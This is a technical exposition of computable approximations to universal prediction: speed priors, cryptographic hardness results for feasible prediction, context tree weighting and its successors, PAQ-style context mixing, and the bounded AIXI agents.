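Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, adopt the speed prior because they want something easier to compute than M. Schmidhuber also means it as a belief about the world. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he points out that most of the data on a computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few hours and very few days. He assumes that a deterministic program computes the universe and that the speed prior determines which program to expect. He infers that large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would use too many computational resources, and that the apparent randomness of radioactive decay comes from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random.

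The evidence from computers is weak because people choose which computations to run and avoid those that take years. We can therefore learn little from the files on a disk about the processes that produce the weather.

A better argument is that whatever produced our data has already finished producing it. Levin remarks that the short programs in Solomonoff's theory run about as fast as the process that generated the data. If so, we can dismiss an explanation that needs far more steps than could have occurred by now. But this only justifies penalizing extremely long running times. It gives no reason to think that an explanation that takes one second to run is a thousand times as likely as an equally short one that takes a quarter of an hour.

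Running time also depends on the reference machine more than program length does. Changing the machine alters lengths by at most a constant, but Filan and colleagues assume only that a universal machine can simulate others with a polynomial slowdown. If the simulation squares every running time, the Kt value of the 20-bit program rises from 60 to 100 and that of the 50-bit program from 56 to 62. The Kt prior's preference for the fast program increases from 2^4 to 2^38. Quantum physics could make the difference even larger. The obvious way to simulate 1,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, on an ordinary machine takes around 2^1000 steps. The Kt prior would penalize an explanation that uses this simulation by about 1,000 bits, but a prior based on a quantum machine would not.

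A speed penalty does not require Schmidhuber's assumption of determinism. The Kt prior penalizes each random coin flip by one bit of program length, as M does. Schmidhuber's prior penalizes it by two bits. The larger penalty suits his view that nature's coin flips are pseudorandom, but it is also why the proof for random sources fails.

One can use a speed penalty without believing the physical argument for it. The bound on log loss for a deterministic sequence holds whatever produced the sequence, and the Kt prior's bound is larger than M's by only log₂ of the running time. If simulating the source takes 10^30 steps, that is about 100 bits over the whole sequence. This seems a sounder defence than the physical one, because the extra loss is small for any source that an ordinary computer could simulate in a remotely practical time, and the prior becomes computable.

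### What the speed priors cost to compute

Both speed priors are computable because the penalty on running time limits how much an unfinished program can still add. A six-bit program that has printed nothing for t steps can still add 1/64 to M, however large t is, but at most 1/(64t) to the Kt prior. The error in the forecast therefore has a known limit that shrinks as the computation continues.

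The missing weight shrinks much faster for Schmidhuber's prior than for the Kt prior. After k phases, the remaining computations can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior, but up to 2/(k + 1) to the Kt prior. The Kt bound is larger because the machine has not yet tried any program longer than k bits, and together these programs can carry a lot of weight if each is fast. Ten phases bring the missing weight below one in a thousand for Schmidhuber's prior. The Kt prior needs about 2,000 phases by this method, and the last of them takes on the order of 2^2000 steps. Longer sequences usually have smaller probabilities, so they need even more phases.

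Filan and colleagues prove the results in the table for a sequence of n bits. The computing times are for approximations with any chosen relative accuracy.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on deterministic polynomial-time sequences | Order log n | Order log n |
| Excess loss on random sources with polynomial-time estimates | No useful bound | Order √(n log n) |
| Computing time for any sequence | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
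| Polynomial time for every sequence | Impossible | Impossible |
| Computing time on a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial in n | At most exponential in a power of n |

The impossibility proof applies Putnam's argument to programs with limited running time. If a polynomial-time program could closely approximate one of these priors, Putnam's procedure would also run in polynomial time, and the approximation would mispredict every bit of a sequence on which it should make only about log n errors.

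The proof's time bound for Schmidhuber's prior is polynomial in the length of the data, but it also contains a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length in bits of the program that prints the data. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is 2^2000.

Filan and colleagues describe a method for polynomial-time prediction that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. The user first picks a polynomial limit on running time and a logarithmic limit on how much of a program the machine may read. A single polynomial-time predictor then learns every source within those limits. It has no guarantee for sources that need a higher-degree polynomial running time, whereas the Kt prior covers polynomials of every degree without the user having to choose one.

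For a sequence of n bits, Catt and Hutter instead include only programs of exactly n bits and stop after n² phases, which gives up any guarantee of convergence to the full speed prior. Their algorithm still takes on the order of n⁴ · 2^n steps, or about 10^38 for a sequence of 100 bits. They calculate that a quantum computer could reduce this to the order of n⁴ · 2^(n/2), or about 10^23 for the same sequence. Penalizing running time limits how long each program runs, but the number of candidate programs still doubles with every bit of length. If the assumptions behind modern cryptography are correct, no search method can always avoid this problem.

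## Why short programs can be infeasible to find

A time limit makes prediction computable, so the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. Let M_T(x) be the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin flips, prints something that starts with x within T steps. A program can compute M_T(x) by trying all 2^T sequences of T flips, but even T = 1,000 would take about 10^301 runs.

Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, point out that time-bounded Solomonoff induction would be easy if P = NP, that is, if computers could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, but no one has disproved it. Putnam's argument needs no unproven assumption, but his sequences take longer to compute than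 the predictor they defeat. To show that quickly generated data can defeat every feasible predictor, we need an assumption from cryptography.

### A cipher with a 128-bit key

A stream cipher is a program that expands a short secret key into a long stream of bits, which a sender combines with a message to hide it. Suppose the key is 128 random bits, the cipher program takes 10,000 bits, and a predictor sees a million bits of the stream. The program and the key together describe the stream in about 10,128 bits, so M's total log loss is at most about that much.

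Most of this allowance is for learning the cipher. A predictor with the cipher built in can use a mixture that gives each possible key a weight of 2^(−128). Each bit of the stream rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so at first the mixture loses about one bit for each bit of the stream. After 138 bits, the expected number of wrong keys left is about 1/1,000, and prediction is nearly perfect from then on. The total loss never exceeds 128 bits.

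A computer can check one key in a tiny fraction of a second, but a billion computers each checking a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try all 2^128 keys. The speed priors don't help, because the cipher is fast. If the cipher prints the stream in a billion steps, the Kt prior's bound on the loss is only about 30 bits higher than M's. The program with the right key keeps a good weight, but so do the 2^128 − 1 equally fast programs with wrong keys.

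If the cipher is secure, cleverer methods fail too. Suppose a feasible predictor reliably predicted the million bits with a total loss at least 20 bits below a million. On real coin flips, the probability of this would be at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million, because the predictor's probabilities for all possible sequences sum to at most one, so at most a fraction 2^(−20) of the sequences can each receive at least 2^20 times the probability that a fair coin gives them. Adding up the predictor's loss would therefore distinguish the stream from coin flips, and a cipher of this kind is secure only if no feasible test can do that. So a feasible predictor's average loss is about one bit or more for each bit of the stream, while M's is about 0.01.

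The example assumes that no feasible test can distinguish the cipher's output under a random key from coin flips. No one has proved this for any cipher. The key must be random because, for any particular key, there is a fast program that contains it and predicts perfectly. The stream defeats all feasible predictors at once, unlike Putnam's sequences, and is quick to compute, unlike the difficult sequences in Legg's theorem.

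### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time and may use random choices. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but no efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, also list candidates based on discrete logarithms and on lattices, and note that a quantum computer could break the ones based on factoring and discrete logarithms.

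A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Levin observes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that this string cannot be random in Kolmogorov's sense, since the seed and the generator describe it. He adds that detecting this may take an unrealistic amount of time, such as the time needed to search every seed.

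One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A generator is a one-way function, because anyone who could find seeds could recognise its outputs. Building a generator from a one-way function f is simplest when f maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Such a function can be modified to have a hard-core bit, which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) much better than chance. The generator applies f repeatedly, starting from the seed, and outputs the hard-core bit at each step. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby later showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

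The assumption that P ≠ NP is not known to be enough to guarantee secure ciphers. It implies only that some instances of a problem are hard, whereas a secure cipher requires randomly chosen instances to be hard. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) calls it a major open question whether the first kind of hardness implies the second. A cipher also requires a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions, since the sender must know the key.

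Letting a learner choose its own data does not remove the difficulty. A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom function, in which a short key determines a random-looking output for every input. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why no efficient learner can learn every function that a small circuit computes, even if it can ask for the function's output on any input. Such a learner would predict the pseudorandom function accurately but not a truly random one, so its accuracy would distinguish the two, which no efficient algorithm can do.

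### If one-way functions do not exist

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, announced that the converse also holds, so that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". The relevant function takes T coin flips, runs them as a program on the reference machine for T steps, and returns whatever the machine prints. Inverting this function on the data x gives a program that prints x. If the inversion picks at random among all such programs, in the right proportions, we can run the chosen program a little longer and use its next bit as a sample from M_T's forecast.

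*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as taking the output of an efficient random process and returning coin flips that could have produced it, with nearly the same distribution as the real ones. This requires more than ordinary inversion, but Impagliazzo and Luby had shown that any function for which this is infeasible can be turned into a one-way function. Universal extrapolation is therefore feasible if there are no one-way functions. Dominance limits the regret of M_T's forecasts against every source that runs within the time limit, as it does for M.

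Liu and Pass's theorem concerns K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm miscalculates K^t for at least 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for some polynomial p. Almost all n-bit strings are incompressible, so the hard part is recognising the exceptions. The answer "n" is too high by more than 10 bits for fewer than one string in a thousand.

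One half of the proof uses a function that takes a number l and a program, runs the program's first l bits for t steps, and returns l and the output. Anyone who can invert this function can look for a one-bit program that prints x, then a two-bit program, and so on. The other half uses a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short, fast programs and random strings almost never do, so an algorithm for K^t could tell the two apart. But these outputs are usually so rare that an algorithm could be wrong on all of them and still be right on nearly every string. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness, which makes its outputs a noticeable fraction of all strings.

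The theorem also holds if the algorithm has to find the shortest program as well as its length. Accepting slightly longer descriptions does not remove the difficulty. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if almost-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample.

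### Average cases and worst cases

Impagliazzo and Levin omitted their proofs. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) contains the first written proof and extends the result to predicting unknown sources. The theorems differ in which cases the algorithm must handle.

| Result | Task | Cases in which it must succeed | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo and Levin | Estimate M_T(x) | Most x from any unknown source that runs in time T | If and only if there are no one-way functions |
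| Liu and Pass | Compute K^t(x) | Nearly all uniformly random x | If and only if there are no one-way functions |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023 | Predict an unknown source | Most sources that an efficient random process picks, at most steps | If and only if there are no one-way functions |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025 | Predict an unknown source | Every source within limits on time and program length, at most steps | If an efficient algorithm can approximate K^t for every x |

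The 2023 learner may fail on a few secrets, because its running time grows exponentially with the secret's computational depth. Depth is roughly the number of extra bits a fast description needs compared with the shortest one. A random 128-bit key has almost no depth, because no description of it is much shorter than 128 bits. A deep key would have a short description that takes an extremely long time to run. Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings, so even someone trying to defeat the learner could not feasibly find a secret that would.

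The 2025 result covers every secret, but it makes a stronger assumption, that an algorithm can approximate K^t for every string x and every time limit t by returning a value between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a logarithmic term. Whether the absence of one-way functions would be enough is an open question. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to use. One that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30 steps for 1,000 bits, so there might be no practical universal predictor even if one-way functions don't exist.

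Short programs could be hard to find even if prediction were efficient. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. The 2023 learner would work there. But in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima show that if NP is hard on average, then it is also hard on average to estimate, even roughly, the length of the shortest program that predicts nearly as well as possible. A predictor in Pessiland could therefore come close to the ideal by sampling from the many programs that fit the data, without finding one close to the shortest.

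### Paying for the key in every block

The 2025 paper also describes a predictor whose guarantee needs no unproved assumption. It divides the data into short blocks and lets programs read all the earlier blocks. To predict the next bit, it runs random programs until one prints the bits seen so far in the current block, then uses that program's next bit. With 20-bit blocks, this takes about a million attempts times a constant, because roughly one random program in a million contains the right bits. If some efficient algorithm can predict a family of sources to any fixed accuracy, this method can too, given a suitable time limit. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the constant may make it too slow to use.

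On the cipher stream, this predictor does no better than guessing. A program containing the key could print the next block, but the key takes 128 bits and the block only 20, so a program that writes out the block itself is shorter. With longer blocks, the key's 128 bits would be spread over more output, but the predictor would then need more than 2^128 attempts. In M, the key's 128 bits count only once, because a short program can recover the key from the earlier blocks by trying every possible key.

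For the same reason, the order of the data matters to a feasible predictor. Suppose the predictor has the cipher built in, and the data contain both the key and the million-bit stream. If the key comes first, the predictor loses 128 bits on it and can then compute the stream, but if the key comes last, it loses about a million bits. M's total loss is nearly the same either way, because Kolmogorov complexity has symmetry of information, which means that the number of bits needed to describe two objects hardly depends on which is described first. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that time-bounded versions of this property fail in general. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a related result, that if one-way functions exist, the lengths of the fast programs that print an infinite sequence's beginnings do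 not determine how well efficient betting strategies can do on it.

### How much data is like a cipher stream

Goldberg and colleagues point out that the hardness results concern very broad tasks, such as learning every small circuit or every distribution that an efficient program can sample. They expect narrower tasks to be more tractable. The results therefore do not show that weather or speech is infeasible to predict. A predictor of natural data has to handle only the sources that occur, and most of these were not designed to hide anything.

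Some everyday data are designed so that short programs for them are infeasible to find. Encrypted traffic is one example, and a secure hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is another. A feasible predictor can compute the hash if the file comes first, but if the hash comes first, it cannot work out an unfamiliar file from it. When a web page contains the 256-bit hash of a file the predictor has never seen, the predictor needs about 256 bits to encode the hash, while the prose around it remains as predictable as before.

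Short programs can also be hard to find when the data doesn't come from a cipher. Suppose each example has a row of random bits and a label that shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. If all the labels are correct, linear algebra finds the positions quickly. If a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong, no efficient method is known, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the difficulty of such problems. Scientists inferring hidden causes from noisy measurements may face similar problems, although a noisy inverse problem can have structure that makes it easy.

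Quantum computers could predict some of these sources, such as those based on factoring, but probably not all of them. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that no efficient quantum algorithm can universally predict sequences of quantum states, even on average, if "one-way puzzles" exist. These are puzzles that a quantum computer can generate together with their answers but cannot efficiently solve.

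Failure to compress data doesn't show whether their source is random or pseudorandom. The output of a secure generator passes every feasible test for randomness, so a short program may have produced data that look like pure noise. If Schmidhuber is right that radioactive decay is pseudorandom, M would eventually learn to predict it, but if the generator is secure, no feasible experiment could distinguish the decays from true chance.

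## Exact mixtures over small model classes: context tree weighting and its successors

Another computable approach keeps the Bayesian mixture exact but shrinks the class of sources until the sum is fast enough to compute. The dominance bound still holds for every source that remains. But a useful class needs many members, and adding them up one at a time takes too long. In *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) found a large class whose members overlap so much that a short recursion can sum over all of them. Their method, context tree weighting (CTW), predicts each bit from the few bits just before it.

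### Arithmetic coding

Willems and colleagues wanted to compress files, and arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, it divides the current interval among the possible symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities and keeps the part for the symbol that occurred. Suppose the predictor gives 0 a probability of 3/4 as the first symbol and, after that 0, gives 1 a probability of 1/3. If 0 always gets the lower part, the string 01 narrows the interval to [0, 0.75) and then to [0.5, 0.75). The binary fractions that begin 0.10 fill exactly this interval, so the encoder sends the two bits 10. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions, and recovers each symbol by finding which part contains the number those bits encode.

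The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole string, so a probable string needs few digits. With exact arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than the total log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) notes that using 32-bit or 64-bit precision adds negligible length. It also describes the reverse construction, which turns a compressor into a predictor by giving each string a probability proportional to 2^(−compressed length).

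### A coin of unknown bias

The simplest part of CTW predicts a coin whose bias is unknown. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability of another zero is

(a + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator is an exact Bayesian mixture over every possible bias, with a prior that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. Multiplying its estimates for successive bits gives the KT probability of the whole string, which depends only on how many zeros and ones the string contains. On any string of n bits, the regret against the best fixed bias is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, which is about 11 bits for a string of a million bits.

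Laplace's rule adds 1 to each count instead of 1/2. Willems and colleagues point out that it has no such bound that holds for all biases. On a million zeros in a row, it loses about 20 bits, while the KT estimate loses 10.8.

### Trees of contexts

A context is the string of bits just before the one to be predicted. Each source in CTW's class assigns every context its own probability that the next bit is 1, and contexts can vary in length. In an example from the 1995 paper, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was a 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. These contexts form a tree whose root splits on the last bit. The branch for 0 splits again on the bit before it, and each of the three leaves holds one of the probabilities.

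Letting the context length vary saves parameters. A source with a fixed memory of k bits needs 2^k parameters, one for each context, even if most of the contexts make no difference. *Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three symbols and a memory of up to five, in which a tree with 13 leaves needs 26 parameters instead of 486.

The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth D. A tree is either a single leaf or a root with two smaller trees below it, so raising D by one squares the number of trees and adds one. The counts for depths 0 to 5 are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At depth 48, which covers six bytes of text, the count has about 50 trillion digits.

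CTW weights each tree by the length of its description, as Solomonoff's prior does with programs. The description starts at the root and has a 1 for each split and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol because they cannot split. A tree described by n symbols has weight 2^(−n). The three-leaf tree has two splits and three leaves, so its weight is 1/32 for any maximum depth greater than two. Flipping a fair coin at each node shallower than the maximum depth, to decide whether it splits, gives the same prior.

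### The recursion

Each node s of the full tree stores the number of zeros and ones that have followed its context. Let P_KT(s) be the KT probability of those bits, and let 0s and 1s be the two longer contexts that add one earlier bit to s. The weighted probability of the node is

P_w(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P_w(0s) · P_w(1s)

and at the maximum depth it is just P_KT(s). The value at the root is the mixture's probability for all the data.

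The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that split there. Each factor in the second term is a sum over all the subtrees on one side. Expanding the product would give every pairing of a left subtree with a right one, each with the correct weight. The recursion multiplies the two sums without expanding the product, so it gets the exact total without listing the trees.

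A new bit changes only the nodes whose contexts match the most recent bits. There is one such node at each depth, so the program updates D + 1 nodes, from the deepest up to the root. At depth 5, updating six of the 63 nodes brings the mixture of all 458,330 trees up to date. To find the probability that the next bit is 0, the program computes the value the root would have after a 0 and divides it by the root's present value. The total time is proportional to the length of the data. This efficiency later led researchers to use CTW as the model inside a planning agent.

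### A depth-1 example

At depth 1 there are only two trees. One uses the same coin for every bit, and the other uses one coin after a 0 and another after a 1. Suppose the data are 010101, preceded by a 1.

| Bits so far | KT, single coin | KT, bits after a 0 | KT, bits after a 1 | Mixture | Probability given to the newest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 0.38 |
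| 010 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.67 |
| 0101 | 3/128 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 21/256 | 0.66 |
| 01010 | 3/256 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 33/512 | 0.79 |
| 010101 | 5/1024 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 105/2048 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the two-coin tree gives the data a probability of 5/16 × 5/16 = 100/1024, and the single coin gives them 5/1024. The mixture averages the two, which gives 105/2048. The two trees began with equal weight, and the two-coin tree now has 20 times the weight of the single coin. The mixture gives a probability of 6/7 that the next symbol is 0.

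The total log loss is 4.3 bits, compared with 7.1 for Laplace's rule on the same string.

### The regret bound

Let S be any tree in the class, with |S| leaves and a description of Γ symbols, and give its leaves any biases at all. If n is at least |S|, CTW's regret against this source on any n bits is less than

Γ + |S| · (½ log₂(n / |S|) + 1)

The Γ bits are the dominance bound for the tree. The remaining bits come from adding up the KT bound for each leaf, and their total is largest when the data is split equally among the leaves. For the three-leaf tree and a million bits of data, the whole bound is about 36 bits. A compressed file may need up to two more bits for the arithmetic coding.

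Willems and colleagues stress that the bound holds for every sequence of every length. It also matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984, under which any method needs about ½ log₂ n bits on average to learn a parameter. M can still do better on particular sources. The three-leaf source has biases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which a short program can state exactly, so M's regret against it stays below a constant. The limit for CTW keeps rising with n because CTW has no way to give round numbers extra weight.

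The weights on the trees can be chosen. At depth 4, the standard weights assign trees code lengths of 1 to 15 bits, while other weights in the recursion would assign 9.4 bits to each of the 677 trees. Kontoyiannis and colleagues make the preference for small trees adjustable and extend the method to larger alphabets. Since the recursion gives the exact total, they can divide any tree's share by it to get that tree's exact posterior probability, which is infeasible for most large classes of models. They applied their method to a recording of nerve impulses with about four million samples, using depths of up to 1,500. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) develops further priors on trees that keep exact recursive inference.

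### What the trees leave out

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers that match CTW on tree sources, and they note that CTW is universal only for sources with limited memory. Some very short programs produce sequences outside that class. One prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without gaps. In the long run, every short pattern of bits occurs in its output as often as it would in coin flips, so no context of fixed length helps to predict the next bit. Every tree, and any mixture of trees, therefore incurs a loss of about one bit for each bit it predicts. The binary digits of π appear to behave the same way, though nobody has proved it. M's total loss on either sequence is at most the length of a short program.

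CTW also compresses copied passages poorly. Suppose 1,000 random bytes appear in a file of otherwise random data and then appear again a million bytes later. A program can produce the second copy from its position and length, which takes on the order of 100 bits. In CTW with depth 48, almost every context in the second copy has occurred exactly once before. After a single observation, the KT estimate gives a probability of only 3/4 that the same bit will follow again. Even if the tree with the longest contexts had all the weight, CTW would need about 3,300 bits to encode the 8,000 bits of the copy. It actually needs close to 8,000, because on random data nearly all the weight goes to small trees.

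Greater depth does not solve this. Willems and colleagues mention a version of CTW with no maximum depth, which eventually compresses any source with stable statistics as well as possible. But this version still has to learn separately what follows each context, and it has no instruction for copying or counting.

### Switching between models

A Bayesian mixture's guarantee is relative to the best single model over the whole sequence, but different models may be best in different parts of it. A large tree predicts worse than a small one at first because it has more biases to learn. Later it may predict better, but in CTW its weight doesn't overtake the small tree's until it has made up for its early losses.

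Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, therefore mix over sequences of models. A sequence specifies which model makes the forecast at each step, and the prior gives a change of model at step t a probability of 1/t. With N models and n steps there are N^n sequences, but the sum takes only about N operations per step, because the sequences that use the same model now can share one weight. The regret against a forecaster who changes between the models m times is at most

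(m + 1) · (log₂ N + log₂ n)

Context tree switching (CTS) applies this at every node of the context tree. CTW gives stopping and splitting a fixed weight of one half each, while CTS allows the choice to change over time. CTS needs the same order of time and memory as CTW. Its bound is CTW's plus (d + 1) log₂ n, where d is the depth of the tree S.

Veness and colleagues compared CTW and CTS on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of 18 files for testing compressors. CTS compressed 14 of the files better than CTW, by up to 7%, and the other four slightly worse. Practical refinements mattered more than switching. On the bibliography file, switching reduced the size from 2.25 to 2.23 bits per byte, while an improved version of CTW reached 1.83.

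Some of these refinements give up the guarantee. The best version of CTS multiplies the stored counts by 0.98 at every update, so older observations count for less. This suits files whose statistics change over time. But for a coin with a fixed bias, the estimate always depends on roughly the last 50 flips, so it keeps fluctuating and the regret grows in proportion to n.

### PAQ and cmix

PAQ is a family of compressors that began with Matt Mahoney's work. They use context mixing, which combines the predictions of many models for each bit. *A Systematic Evaluation of Coding Strategies for Sparse Binary Images* (2020) describes LPAQ, a lightweight version with seven models. Six of them predict from the recent context. The seventh searches the earlier data for the longest match with the most recent bits and predicts whatever followed it. This match model, which the context trees lack, soon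 predicts almost every bit of a long copied passage correctly.

The combination formula dates from PAQ7 in 2005. If model i gives a 1 the probability p_i, the program computes

stretch(p_i) = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

and adds up these values, each multiplied by a weight w_i. It then applies the inverse of the stretch function to turn the sum into a probability p. Once the actual bit x is known, each weight changes by

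α · (x − p) · stretch(p_i)

where α is a small step size.

Suppose two models each have a weight of 0.5 and predict that the next bit is a 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The stretched values are 2.20 and −1.39, the weighted sum is 0.41, and p is 0.6. If the bit is a 1 and α is 0.1, the weights become about 0.59 and 0.44. *Mixing Strategies in Data Compression* (2013) shows that p is a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. It also shows that the update is gradient descent on the log loss. Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks.

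Newer programs in the family keep several sets of weights and use the context to choose between them, which is called gating. After a long match, for example, the program can use a set that gives the matching model a high weight. cmix, whose variants now lead the main text-compression benchmarks, has a network of many gated mixers, each with its own rule for choosing weights.

Programmers developed these methods largely by experiment. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, Knoll and de Freitas (2011) could explain only some parts of PAQ8 in statistical terms. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) later supplied a theory for the mixing network. The paper treats cmix's network as a special case of a broader design in which every mixer learns separately to predict the next bit, with no error signal from later layers.

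### Which of these are Bayesian mixtures

KT, CTW and both forms of switching are exact Bayesian mixtures, so their guarantees follow from dominance. A PAQ mixer only resembles a Bayesian mixture. Its weights can be negative or add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities that the models are correct, and they change by gradient steps rather than in proportion to how well each model predicted the data. The result is still a valid probability for the next bit, so it can be used for arithmetic coding.

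| Method | What it averages over | Rival in the guarantee | Limit on regret after a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT estimate | All biases of a coin | Best fixed bias | 11 bits |
| CTW | All trees and biases | The three-leaf source | 36 bits |
| Switching, two models | All sequences of models | Best forecaster with one switch | 42 bits |
| CTS | Sequences of trees, all biases | The three-leaf source | 95 bits |
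| PAQ mixer | No Bayesian average | Best fixed weights | A constant times 1,000 bits |

The regret bound for the PAQ mixer comes from a general theorem about gradient descent. The log loss is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. If the inputs and weights stay bounded and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the regret against the best fixed weights grows no faster than a constant times √n. With gating, this applies to each set of weights separately. Compressor developers usually tune the step size by experiment, so their programs may not meet the theorem's conditions.

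The limit is much looser, but the rival, the best fixed set of weights, is stronger. It does at least as well as the best single model, since it could give that model a weight of one and the rest zero, and it may do much better. If two models rely on independent evidence and each gives a 1 a probability of 0.9, a Bayesian mixture of the two also gives 0.9, while a PAQ mixer with both weights at one gives 0.988. When one of the models is the true source, a Bayesian mixture is hard to beat, because almost all its weight soon goes to that model. But real files rarely come from any model in the pool, so combining partial evidence can help more than identifying the best model.

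PAQ-style programs still depend on the models programmers supply. A programmer could add a model that recognises counters or the digits of π, but each such pattern needs its own code, while M's sum already includes a program for each.

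## Bounded versions of the AIXI agent

CTW needs so little computation to update its whole mixture that a program can query it thousands of times before making a decision. That made it a natural model for a planning agent to use. Such agents approximate AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting.

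### What AIXI computes

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle t it chooses an action a_t and receives a percept x_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. It looks m cycles ahead and chooses the action

argmax_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{x_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) · Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

where the last sum runs over the programs q that print the percepts x_1 to x_{t+m} when given the actions a_1 to a_{t+m}. This sum is Solomonoff's mixture with the actions as an extra input, and it predicts percepts from every program that fits the agent's history. The rest of the formula is planning. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose the best action in light of what it has seen.

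Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, while lever B gives either 1 every time or nothing, and the two possibilities have equal weight. With one pull left, A is better because its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for B. With ten pulls left, trying B first is better. Half the time this yields 10, and half the time it yields nothing on the first pull and then 5.4 from switching to A, for an average of 7.7, compared with 6 from A alone. AIXI therefore explores when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward given up to get it, without a separate rule for exploring.

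The same calculation can stop the agent from learning. If the prior gives B only a 1% chance of paying, trying B first is worth about 5.4, and an agent that always looks ten pulls ahead will never try it. Unlike a predictor, which observes the next bit whatever it forecast, an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. Solomonoff's bound on total error still holds for AIXI's predictions about those actions, but it does not cover the actions AIXI avoids.

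AIXI is therefore optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 theorem that for every deterministic agent, including AIXI, there is an environment in which the agent's expected future reward keeps falling short of the best possible by nearly a quarter of the full range.

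### AIXItl

AIXI is uncomputable because its mixture over environment programs is uncomputable. One could keep only the programs of at most l bits that run in at most t steps, without changing the planning. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, finds this useless in practice because the agent would still search every sequence of actions and percepts. In chess, its guarantee would cover only rivals that also search by brute force, which play very badly in any reasonable time.

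His alternative, AIXItl, searches over policies, which are programs that read the history and choose an action. With each action, a policy also has to output a claim about how much reward it expects to earn from then on. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through every string of l_P bits and keep those that are valid formal proofs that some policy never overrates itself. A policy overrates itself if its claim exceeds its expected future reward under AIXI's mixture.
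2. Discard the policies that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining policies on the history for up to t steps each. A policy that does not finish in time gets a claim of zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the policy with the highest claim, receive the percept, and return to step 3.

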